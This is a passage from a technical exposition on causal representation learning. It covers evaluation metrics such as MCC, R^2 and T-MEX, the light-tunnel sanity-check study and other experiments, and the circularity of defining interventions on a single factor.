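To test whether a method recovers the factors, researchers need data whose factors they know. They train the method without using the factors, then compare the latents it learns with the true factors. The theorems do not determine the order or scale of the latents, so the comparison must allow for differences in both. Most studies therefore use some form of correlation. This works poorly when the factors are correlated with each other, which is the case causal methods are meant to handle.

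### Three common scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different latent and averages the correlations of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big|\text{corr}(V_i, Z_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $d$ is the number of factors and $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings. The ordinary Pearson correlation suits latents that are linear functions of their factors. Spearman's version compares ranks, so it also gives a perfect score to a latent that is a curved but steadily increasing function of its factor. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated images and sequences, also uses an MCC for models with more latents than factors.

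The second score is a matrix of $R^2$ values. Each entry is the share of one factor's variance explained by a regression on one latent or one group of latents. If the factors are independent, a perfect encoder gives ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the arrows that differ between the learned causal graph and the true one. Some studies count a reversed arrow as one error and others as two.

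In Example B, even a perfect encoder has off-diagonal $R^2$ values of 0.5, because each factor explains half of the other's variance. The spurious latents $V_1$ and $V_2 - V_1$ have an MCC of 0.85, because $V_2 - V_1$ has a correlation of 0.71 with $V_2$.

### How correlation distorts the scores

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, derive the effect on $R^2$ for a linear system. Suppose $V_2 := aV_1 + e$ with independent noise $e$, and a latent captures $V_1$ perfectly and nothing else. It still predicts $V_2$ with

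$$R^2 = \frac{a^2\,\text{Var}(V_1)}{a^2\,\text{Var}(V_1) + \text{Var}(e)}.$$

$R^2$ measures how well a latent predicts a factor, not whether the latent encodes it. In Example B, $R^2$ is 0.5, but reducing the variance of $U_2$ from 1 to 0.01 would raise it to 0.99 without changing the latent.

The MCC has a similar problem. The next table gives its value for four encoders of two standard normal factors.

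| Latents | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ and $G_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $G_1 + 0.5\,G_2$ and $0.5\,G_1 + G_2$ | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| $G_1$ and $G_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| $G_1 + G_2$ and $G_1 - G_2$ | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

At a correlation of 0.9, an encoder that has lost the second factor has an MCC of 0.95. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, derive a formula for the MCC of linearly mixed latents and conclude that it approaches 1 as the factors become perfectly correlated. The last row shows that this does not hold for every mixture, because the difference between two nearly equal factors carries little information about either. Yao and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that a blend like the one in the second row gets an MCC of exactly 1, since its MCC only approaches 1 as the factors become perfectly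 correlated.

Joshi and colleagues found that no metric they tested was reliable in every setting. They computed their latents directly from the factors, so none of the errors could come from training. For linearly mixed latents, the feature-importance score fell close to zero even though the latents had kept all the information. An $R^2$ computed from all the latents together did not depend on the correlation, but it cannot distinguish separate latents from linear mixtures. Small samples inflate the MCC because it picks the best of many pairings. With half as many latents as observations, random latents scored 0.83.

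### Two ways to correct for it

One remedy is to train on correlated factors and test on independent ones. Lippe and colleagues noted that correlations between the factors made it hard to spot spurious correlations between latents and factors, so they computed the final scores for CITRIS on a separate dataset with independently drawn factors. A zero off the diagonal then indicates that the latent does not encode that factor. However, this test requires control over the factors, and the test set contains combinations that were rare in training, so a low score may only mean that the encoder handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

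Yao and colleagues propose a score that works on correlated data. Their test-based measurement exclusivity score (T-MEX) asks whether a latent still depends on a factor once all the other factors are known. For latent $Z_j$ and factor $V_i$, it tests the hypothesis

$$Z_j \perp V_i \mid V_{-i},$$

where $\perp$ stands for independence and $V_{-i}$ for the remaining factors. The score is the number of test results that disagree with the intended pattern, so lower is better. A latent for $V_1$ in Example B passes, because it carries no information about $V_2$ beyond what $V_1$ already gives.

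In one experiment, Yao and colleagues compared three versions of a latent that should capture only the first of three causally related factors. The table shows averages over 50 simulated datasets.

| Encoder | T-MEX | $R^2$, factor 1 | $R^2$, factor 2 | $R^2$, factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Badly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Well trained, then mixed with factors 2 and 3 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

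Mixing factors 2 and 3 into the latent lowered its $R^2$ for both factors. $R^2$ therefore makes the deliberately corrupted latent look less contaminated than the clean one, while T-MEX ranks the two correctly. T-MEX also tracked the error from using each latent to adjust for a confounder when estimating a causal effect. In a test that used videos of ants to estimate how pathogen exposure affects grooming, models with a T-MEX of 0 gave significantly less biased estimates than models with a T-MEX of 1.

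T-MEX needs the true factors. If the printer in Example A makes no faults, T-MEX, like the consistency score, cannot detect that a colour latent encodes only the shape.

### The light tunnel

Most experiments on causal representation learning use synthetic data, often generated to satisfy the assumptions of the method under test. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical device called a light tunnel. It is a long chamber with a lamp at one end, two rotating polarisers and a camera behind them. The factors are the tunnel's five inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the polarisers. The researchers set these inputs, so they know their values exactly.

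The optics are simple. Apart from some overexposure in the centre of the picture, pixel values are roughly linear in the lamp settings. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0,$$

where the small constant $\beta_0$ is there because crossed polarisers still let some light through. This depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polariser frames form a halo that reveals each angle separately. A small network trained with labels predicted the five inputs from new images with an $R^2$ of 0.976, so the information is in the pictures. Other sensors measure infrared and visible light at three positions, the lamp's current and the polariser angles.

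Unlike most synthetic benchmarks, the tunnel is noisy. The lamp flickers at 2 kHz, and the sensors add errors whose size depends partly on the polariser angles. To find out how much such details matter, Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator that uses physical formulas for the sensors and a small neural network for the images.

The experiments tested one method from each of three families, chosen from those with available code. The inputs for each method were simulated from a causal model that satisfied the method's assumptions, so only the mixing function was outside the researchers' control. The table gives averages over five training runs for two of the methods.

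| Method | Score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | SHD | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | Mean $R^2$ for matching factors | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Largest $R^2$ for another factor | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, compares environments with different interventions and assumes linear Gaussian factors. It received 10,000 undisturbed images and another 10,000 for each input intervened on. The evaluation kept as many arrows in the learned graph as the true graph has, so an SHD of 2 means one missing arrow and one false one, and 7.6 means nearly four of each. On real images, the five runs also produced very different graphs. Because the factors were correlated, the score of 0.891 on simulated images may overstate recovery. The same bias may inflate the 0.285 on real images, which makes that low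 score stronger evidence of failure.

CITRIS, which learns from sequences with known intervention targets, was trained on 100,000 observations. Its latents explained 9% of the variance of their own factors, compared with 96% in the original CITRIS experiments. The off-diagonal score, which measures how well latents predict factors other than their own, was 0.62. Gamella and colleagues computed these scores on 1,000 observations with independent inputs, so the 0.62 shows that some latents encoded the wrong factor and is not due to correlation between the factors. Training for longer, changing the number of latents, and fixing which latents belonged to which factor did not help.

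The third method looks for what two different kinds of measurement, or views, have in common. The camera image depends on all five inputs, while the lamp's current and the first two light sensors' readings depend only on the three colours. From this pair, the method recovered the colours, even though different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates one of its assumptions. It should also have recovered each polariser angle when the image was paired with that polariser's angle sensor, but it did not. The sensor measures the angle almost directly, and its encoder learned to pass the value through. The image encoder failed to pick up the angle, although the same network recovered both angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993 when trained with labels. Results on simulated data were about as poor.

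### Wrong assumptions or failed training

Gamella and colleagues note that a method can fail because the data violate its assumptions or because training does not find the solution the theory guarantees. They attribute the contrastive method's failure to violated assumptions, because it did well in the simulator, which mainly removes noise. This fits the theory, since the density-ratio argument can break down when observations are noisy. They also suggest that noise may make it harder for the method to detect the interventions.

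CITRIS and the multi-view method also failed in the simulator, so noise cannot fully explain the failures. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of both causes. They checked that the training losses behaved normally, searched over many settings, ran preliminary tests on the kinds of synthetic data used in the original papers, and got help from the researchers who developed the contrastive and multi-view methods. They still cannot rule out that another network architecture or more data would have worked. Small choices could determine whether a method succeeded. For example, the contrastive method failed whenever the noise terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean.

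The study tests only part of what causal representation learning assumes. A computer imposed the causal relations between the inputs, so the study does not test whether the usual causal models describe real systems well. Gamella and colleagues also stress that a method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail on harder ones, but that success on it would not guarantee success elsewhere.

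After discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, they published corrections that clarify why different inputs give different images and fix an incorrect statement about the $R^2$ scores of the multi-view method. They now accept that these scores need not be near zero for factors the views do not share, since the factors are correlated. "The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?" comes closest to a reply from the developers of the multi-view method, since Dingling Yao was lead author of both this paper and the multi-view paper, and Locatello is a co-author. It cites the light-tunnel study when warning that $R^2$ is easy to misread when factors are causally dependent. This objection applies to high scores for the wrong factors. It does not explain the low scores for the polariser angles, because correlation between factors can only make a latent look more informative.

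### Robot arms and dominoes

Two papers from October 2026 apply causal methods to images of simulated physical systems. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) try to recover the six joint angles of a robot arm from two camera views. In their first experiment, the data satisfy all the usual assumptions, including two different perfect interventions on each joint. The method is trained without labels, but scoring uses 1,000 labelled examples to set the scale and offset of each latent. The table compares the method's mean squared error, averaged over the joints, with that of RoboPEPP, a supervised system.

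| Method | Labelled share of training data | Error (squared radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Acartürk and colleagues | None | 0.105 |
| RoboPEPP | 1% | 0.153 |
| RoboPEPP | 5% | 0.081 |
| RoboPEPP | 10% | 0.048 |
| RoboPEPP | 100% | 0.006 |

Acartürk and colleagues call their result comparable to RoboPEPP with 5% of the labels, although it is worse on four of the six joints. The typical error ranges from 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 degrees for the worst. The result is progress towards recovering individual factors from images, but it relies on a simulator that can carry out every intervention the theorem requires.

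Their second experiment uses continuous videos in which each environment mainly moves one joint but the others move too. It aims only to recover a block of factors. Their theorem guarantees this if no factor outside the block affects one inside it and the interventions change the block in enough different ways. The videos violate these conditions, so the experiment tests whether the method still works when the theorem doesn't apply. With 32 latents in total, the latents reserved for the block predicted the joint angles with an $R^2$ of 0.23 when the model was trained only to reconstruct its input, and 0.61 when a penalty based on the theorem was added. The penalty also lowered the $R^2$ for all the latents together from 0.77 to 0.67. The method therefore concentrates information about the joints in the latents reserved for them, but the score does not show whether those latents also contain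 other information, and the joints may be mixed within them.

In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from known factors, giving their model labels for every variable in the scene. The model has to learn the causal graph, partly by choosing its own interventions. In a simulated system of dominoes with a pusher, a bell and a light, it recovered the true graph in all three training runs when given 1,800 additional records from interventions, but the same number of additional passive observations left six edges without a direction. Across eight tasks, the full system had the lowest SHD on six, with a perfect graph on two, but on the others its graphs had between four and nine errors.

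This experiment also shows that accurate latents do not guarantee accurate predictions about interventions. Ding and colleagues compared two ways of aligning the latents with the values set by interventions. One adjusts the scale of each latent separately, and the other retrains part of the model. Retraining gave a lower error when reading the variables from images, 11.4 against 12.9 (in thousandths). But for interventions stronger than those in training, its error in predicting the effects on other variables was higher, 20.4 against 6.5. Retraining changes several parts of the model at once, so the comparison does not show which change was responsible.

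### Proteins and gene perturbations

Biology has many datasets with interventions, but the factors are usually unknown. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) therefore mixes real measurements artificially. It uses the activity of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine experimental conditions as the factors, and turns them into 100 noisy measurements through a random linear map. The method has to recover the factors from these measurements, given the causal graph and the proteins each condition targets.

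Their approach deals with the noise that the contrastive method could not handle, though only for linear mixing. Empirical Bayes uses the distribution of all the measurements to improve the estimate for each one. If $y$ is a true value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $f$ is the density of the measurements, the best estimate of the true value is

$$y + \sigma^2\, \frac{d}{dy} \ln f(y).$$

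For example, if the true values and the noise are both standard normal, this equals $y/2$, so the method moves each measurement halfway towards the mean. On the protein data, the method roughly halved the median error in the factors compared with principal component analysis, a standard method that uses no causal information. But a version that ignored the intervention targets did about as well, so most of the improvement came from removing noise. The targets did help on fully simulated data with an intervention on every factor. Wu and colleagues point out that the protein experiments target only six of the 11 proteins and that the assumed graph is a simplification.

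Squires and colleagues applied their linear method to data from real gene perturbations, where nobody knows the true factors. The data come from 90,000 lung cancer cells, each with one of 83 mutations of the cancer gene KRAS or the normal version. They chose ten mutations with large effects as interventions, used cells with the normal gene as the undisturbed environment, and measured the activity of 100 genes involved in cell growth.

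To check the result, they set the fitted model's smallest coefficients to zero and generated new data from the modified model, which the method then recovered. This confirms that the algorithm works with coefficients of a realistic size, but a wrong model of the cells could pass the same test. The simulated samples were also far larger than the real sample.

Some of the assumptions can be tested on the real cells. If a mutation changes only one mechanism, the precision matrices with and without it differ by a matrix of rank 1 or 2. Squires and colleagues turn this into a statistical test, and a higher rank would count against the model. The test is relevant here because all ten interventions alter the same gene, and it is not obvious that each affects only one mechanism. But passing it would not prove that the factors are right, since a mutation that changes only one factor's noise would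 also pass. Correctly predicting the combined effect of two perturbations would not prove it either, because spurious models that fit the separate experiments make the same prediction when the perturbations have different targets.

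## What counts as an intervention on one factor

To apply their method to cancer cells, Squires and colleagues had to assume that each mutation changed a single mechanism, although nobody knew the cells' factors. All causal definitions of disentanglement depend on such judgements. It seems we can't tell that an action changed only one factor unless we already know the factors and how they affect one another, which is what we wanted to learn.

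Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, trace the problem to a common definition of an intervention on a variable as an action that affects only that variable and its descendants. Identifying the descendants requires the causal graph, but the usual way to find the graph is through interventions. Philosophers have raised an older version of this objection against definitions of causation in terms of manipulation, which seem circular because to manipulate something is to cause it to change (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

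### A prediction that cannot fail

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the circle with a conversation between two researchers, Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, $V_1$ and $V_2$, whose covariance matrix is the one in Example B, and does not know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that $V_1$ causes $V_2$. She tells him to set $V_2$ to 5 and predicts that $V_1$ will remain normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

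On Omar's first attempt, $V_2$ still varies, with a variance of 7, so he has not set it to 5. On his second, $V_2$ is always 5 but $V_1$ is always 1. This contradicts the prediction, but Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on $V_1$ as well. On his third attempt, $V_2$ is always 5 and $V_1$ has its usual distribution, and Sofia concludes that she was right.

No experiment can refute Sofia's model, because she accepts an attempt only if $V_1$ keeps its distribution, which is what she predicted. A constant is independent of everything, so once $V_2$ always equals 5 and $V_1$ keeps its distribution, the joint distribution has to match her prediction, whichever way the arrow runs. Someone who believes that $V_2$ causes $V_1$ could defend that model in the same way. Under that model, $V_1$ should have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, and its defender could dismiss Omar's third attempt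 on the grounds that he had disturbed $V_1$.

### Actions and interpretations

Jørgensen and colleagues make the missing step explicit. They start with a set of actions, each of which produces some distribution of raw observations, such as images. A representation computes variables $Z$ from those observations, and a causal model consists of a graph over the variables and a mechanism for each. An interpretation is a rule that determines which actions count as which interventions in the model. The model is interventionally valid if its prediction is correct whenever the rule applies:

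$$d \in \mathrm{Int}(a) \ \Rightarrow\ P_a(Z) = P_M^{\,d}(Z).$$

Here $\mathrm{Int}(a)$ is the set of interventions that action $a$ counts as, $P_a$ is the distribution observed under the action, and $P_M^{\,d}$ is the distribution that model $M$ predicts for intervention $d$.

Sofia's rule counts an action as an intervention if it gives the target variables the right mechanisms, leaves all other mechanisms unchanged and creates no dependencies that the graph forbids. Together, these conditions are equivalent to $P_a(Z) = P_M^{\,d}(Z)$. Under this rule, every model that fits the undisturbed data is interventionally valid.

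If every action changes the distribution of the variables, a model with an arrow between every pair of them can reproduce all the experimental results after the fact, because we can replace as many mechanisms as necessary for each action. With two or more variables, several different models can do this.

### An impossibility result

One might hope for a better rule that still meets some reasonable requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues consider these four:

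- An action that produces exactly the distribution predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predictions.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions we include in the model.
- An action that creates dependencies forbidden by the graph does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule that meets all four requirements is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change the distribution. Suppose the rule counts action $a$ as intervention $d$. By the fourth requirement, the distribution under $a$ is compatible with the graph, so some intervention $b$, which may replace every mechanism, reproduces it exactly. Add $b$ to the interventions under consideration. The action now counts as $b$ by the first requirement, and still counts as $d$ by the third. The second requires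 $b$ and $d$ to have the same prediction. Since the prediction for $b$ matches the observations, the prediction for $d$ does too, so the model can never be wrong.

Avoiding the circle therefore means giving up at least one requirement. Dropping only the fourth helps little, because every model with an arrow between each pair of variables remains valid. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a rule that violates only the third, but they do not expect it to be useful. The table shows three more promising rules.

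| What counts as the intervention | Requirement given up | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Only actions that look like perfect interventions | The first | An action that is perfect on one factor and soft on another can refute a model that describes all the data |
| Any action that gives the target its new mechanism, whatever else it changes | The second | An action that changes two factors can refute such a model |
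| Only the simplest of these actions | The first and second | Someone has to define simplicity without using the model |

### Total cholesterol and other ambiguous targets

A stylised example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows how a rule of this kind can refute a model. A heart disease score has a mean of 2 × LDL − HDL, where LDL and HDL are the levels of low-density and high-density lipoprotein. A researcher records only their sum, total cholesterol. Without intervention, LDL and HDL are independent with equal variance, so each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an average increase of 0.5 in the score. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising the total by one unit raises the score by 0.5.

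The model's prediction is correct for a diet that raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each. But a diet that raises only LDL by one unit raises the score by 2, and a diet that raises only HDL by one unit lowers the score by 1. If all three diets count as the same intervention, the model is wrong. Reversing the arrow does not help, because raising LDL by half a unit raises the score by 1 and total cholesterol by 0.5, whereas the reversed model predicts a rise in total cholesterol of only 1/6. Under Sofia's rule, the original model is still correct, because only the diet that raises LDL and HDL equally counts as an intervention on total cholesterol.

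*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) attributes part of the historical dispute about high-cholesterol diets to ambiguity about how an intervention on total cholesterol changes LDL and HDL. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) asks modellers to specify these changes. If they allow only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, the simpler model, which uses only total cholesterol, has a smaller error. Jørgensen and colleagues object that the same question then arises for LDL, since modellers must say what counts as an intervention on it.

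Merging variables can also make a model valid. If an outcome depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ only through their sum, and some actions change both, those actions refute a model that keeps $X_1$ and $X_2$ separate under the table's second rule. A model that contains only the sum and the outcome is valid.

The rule based on simplicity suits everyday experiments. To learn how smoking affects the heart, we would exclude participants who also started exercising to compensate, because taking up smoking alone is a simpler change. But simplicity can mean different things. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine six positions in a row, with rewards alternating between +1 and −1 from left to right. If the simplest way to go left is to choose evenly among the three positions there, the person gets +1 two times in three, and a model that predicts this is valid. If the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps,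 the person always ends at the second position, where the reward is −1, and the model is wrong.

### A machine with two knobs

The choice of actions can also determine the factors. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a box with knobs and a window. When we turn the knobs, we see arms and hinges move inside. Whether a knob changes one variable or several depends on how we describe the positions and angles, and opening the box does not necessarily settle the question.

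Take a simpler machine that draws a disc whose size $s$ and hue $h$ depend on two knobs:

$$s = k_1 + k_2, \qquad h = k_1 - k_2.$$

Each knob changes both size and hue. But the mixed variables

$$m_1 = \frac{s + h}{2} = k_1, \qquad m_2 = \frac{s - h}{2} = k_2$$

respond to one knob each. Relative to the knobs, an encoder that outputs $m_1$ and $m_2$ is disentangled, and one that outputs size and hue is not. If a second machine has one knob for size and another for hue, the verdict is reversed. The table gives the IRS of each latent when every knob has two equally likely positions, 0 and 1, and the factors are whatever the machine's own knobs control.

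| Latent | Knobs that mix size and hue | Separate knobs for size and hue |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $h$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $m_1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $m_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, generalizes this ambiguity. Building on work by Peter Spirtes, he shows that two different sets of variables can describe the same linear causal system equally well, which suggests that neither set is the correct one.

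Even if we settle on size and hue as the variables, the causal direction between them still depends on the knobs. Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose that $X$ causes $Y$ if every elementary action either changes $X$ while preserving the relation between $X$ and $Y$, or leaves $X$ alone and changes that relation. Suppose we keep the first knob, which raises size and hue together, and replace the second. Under this definition, hue causes size if the new knob changes only size, and size causes hue if it changes only hue.

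Their example of a rabbit hutch is more natural. If there is plenty of food, adding rabbits changes the total amount of food eaten but not the amount per rabbit, while giving the rabbits an appetiser changes both. The amount per rabbit therefore causes the total. If food is short, adding rabbits changes the amount per rabbit but not the total, while providing more food changes both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

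### Recovered factors and wrong predictions

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that, in causal representation learning, recovering the graph and the factors up to permutation and elementwise transformation does not guarantee correct predictions about actions. In their example, $V_1$ affects $V_2$, both have variance 1, and three actions are possible.

| Action | Mean of $V_1$ | Mean of $V_2$ | Correlation |
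|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A learner receives linear mixtures of the factors from the first three rows. Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ each behave like a perfect intervention on one factor, the theorem of Squires and colleagues applies, and the learner recovers the factors and the graph. Then somebody carries out $a_3$, which gives $V_1$ the same distribution as $a_1$ does and so counts as the same intervention under either of the first two rules in the table of interpretations. The learner's model predicts a mean of 0.5 for $V_2$, but the observed mean is 1.

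In this example, $a_3$ also changed the mechanism of $V_2$, but a learner who says so only because the prediction failed is repeating Sofia's argument. The theorem still holds, because it covers only actions in the training data. The standard recovery target preserves interventional validity under the table's second rule if we assume that every possible action, future as well as past, changes a single factor.

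Jørgensen and colleagues also conclude that no representation is uniquely the true one. They call a representation causal if it has an interventionally valid model for a stated interpretation and set of interventions. Many representations can meet this condition, including a constant latent, so a useful representation has to satisfy further criteria. Rescaled versions of the same factors are equally good. Von Kügelgen and colleagues had held that an arbitrary scale makes it impossible to predict the exact outcomes of interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that setting a latent to 3 can mean an action after which the encoder outputs 3, which is no harder to predict than an intervention in the original units.

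### Protocols and background knowledge

Scientists rarely argue like Sofia. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful experiments rely on protocols, background knowledge and conventions that restrict which actions count. In a drug trial, for example, taking a pill may help patients recover through the placebo effect even if the drug does nothing. Researchers know about this effect in advance and can control for it by giving other patients a dummy pill. They judge the treatment by what they already know about pills and expectations, and the recovery rate can still differ from what they predicted.

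Knowing how an action works is itself causal knowledge, so an account that relies on it does not define causation in non-causal terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that an account based on interventions can still be informative. To test a model, we only need to know how the action works without assuming the result under test. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* proposes a similar standard, under which an intervention is well-defined if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. An intervention on total cholesterol does poorly by this standard because changes in LDL and HDL have different effects.

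Protocols work well for factors that have a name and a control, such as the lamp settings in the light tunnel. They help less when the factors are unknown, because a protocol then describes what the experimenter did to the apparatus but not which latent factor changed. Janzing and Garrido Mejia also doubt that finding out what an action affects is generally easier than finding out how the variables affect one another. In an electrical device, both tasks require following wires. An abstract quantity such as gross national product has no wires, and it is unclear which policies would count as interventions on it.

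Artificial neural networks are an exception. An engineer can overwrite a single neuron's activation, and the network's architecture supplies the causal graph, so Jørgensen and colleagues see no ambiguity in interventions on single neurons. The ambiguity returns when researchers treat a group of neurons as a concept, such as the country a city is in.

### One factor at a time as a hypothesis

Theorists can also treat it as an empirical assumption that each intervention acts on a single factor. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make this assumption in the spirit of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The assumption is not circular if some possible data would contradict it.

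The two mixing knobs barely test the assumption, because they change the disc in two different directions and we can always choose one variable for each. A third knob that changes only the size could contradict the assumption, because two variables can't account for three directions of change if each knob changes only one variable. Restricting the form of the mechanisms can also make the assumption testable with fewer actions, as in the rank test of Squires and colleagues. Passing such tests supports the assumption for the actions tried so far, but $a_3$ shows that the next action may still violate it.

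### Choosing variables by sparse change

Another reply is that the right variables are those in which most changes are simple. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a child who places a ball on a sloping track, where two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child may choose higher starting positions without changing how speed depends on position. Moving the light barriers changes that dependence but leaves the starting positions the same. But to change the distribution of speeds while keeping the distribution of positions at each speed the same, we would have to change the starting positions and move the barriers, matching the two changes carefully. If most changes are simple, this favours drawing the arrow from position to speed.

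The argument assumes that changing the child and moving the barriers are each a single action. Once the actions are given, we can use sparsity to choose the variables, as with the ball kicked along the diagonals of a field, but we cannot use it to choose the actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept this and say that the reason some actions are more elementary than others has to come from outside their framework.

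Their definition also requires at least one action for every variable. Jørgensen and colleagues object that this excludes useful models, such as one with a treatment, an outcome and a confounder where people can change only the treatment. Even if that requirement were relaxed, the definition would still start from actions.

### Definitions relative to a set of actions

The objection refutes the idea that a process has one true set of factors regardless of which actions are possible. The causal definitions still work if researchers state which actions are possible and determine, without relying on the model's predictions, which of them count as changes to one factor. The scores for the two machines are then matters of fact, and a learner can get them wrong. A list of actions is also easier to obtain than a list of factors, because an experimenter can record which knob she turned without knowing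 what it changed.

In Example A, this makes even the difference between a confounder and a cause depend on the available actions. Suppose the factory can only change the mix of jobs in the queue or repair the cartridge fault. Adding jobs of type 1 produces more cubes, but nine in ten cubes are still red. Repairing the fault makes every cube red without changing the share of cubes. By Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition, shape then causes colour. Only the operator's override, after which just half of the cubes are red, shows that it does not. Shape is an exact copy of the job type, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that only an action that separates a copy from the original can reveal which of them is the cause. Whether a colour latent should stay the same when the shape changes therefore depends on whether the override is available.
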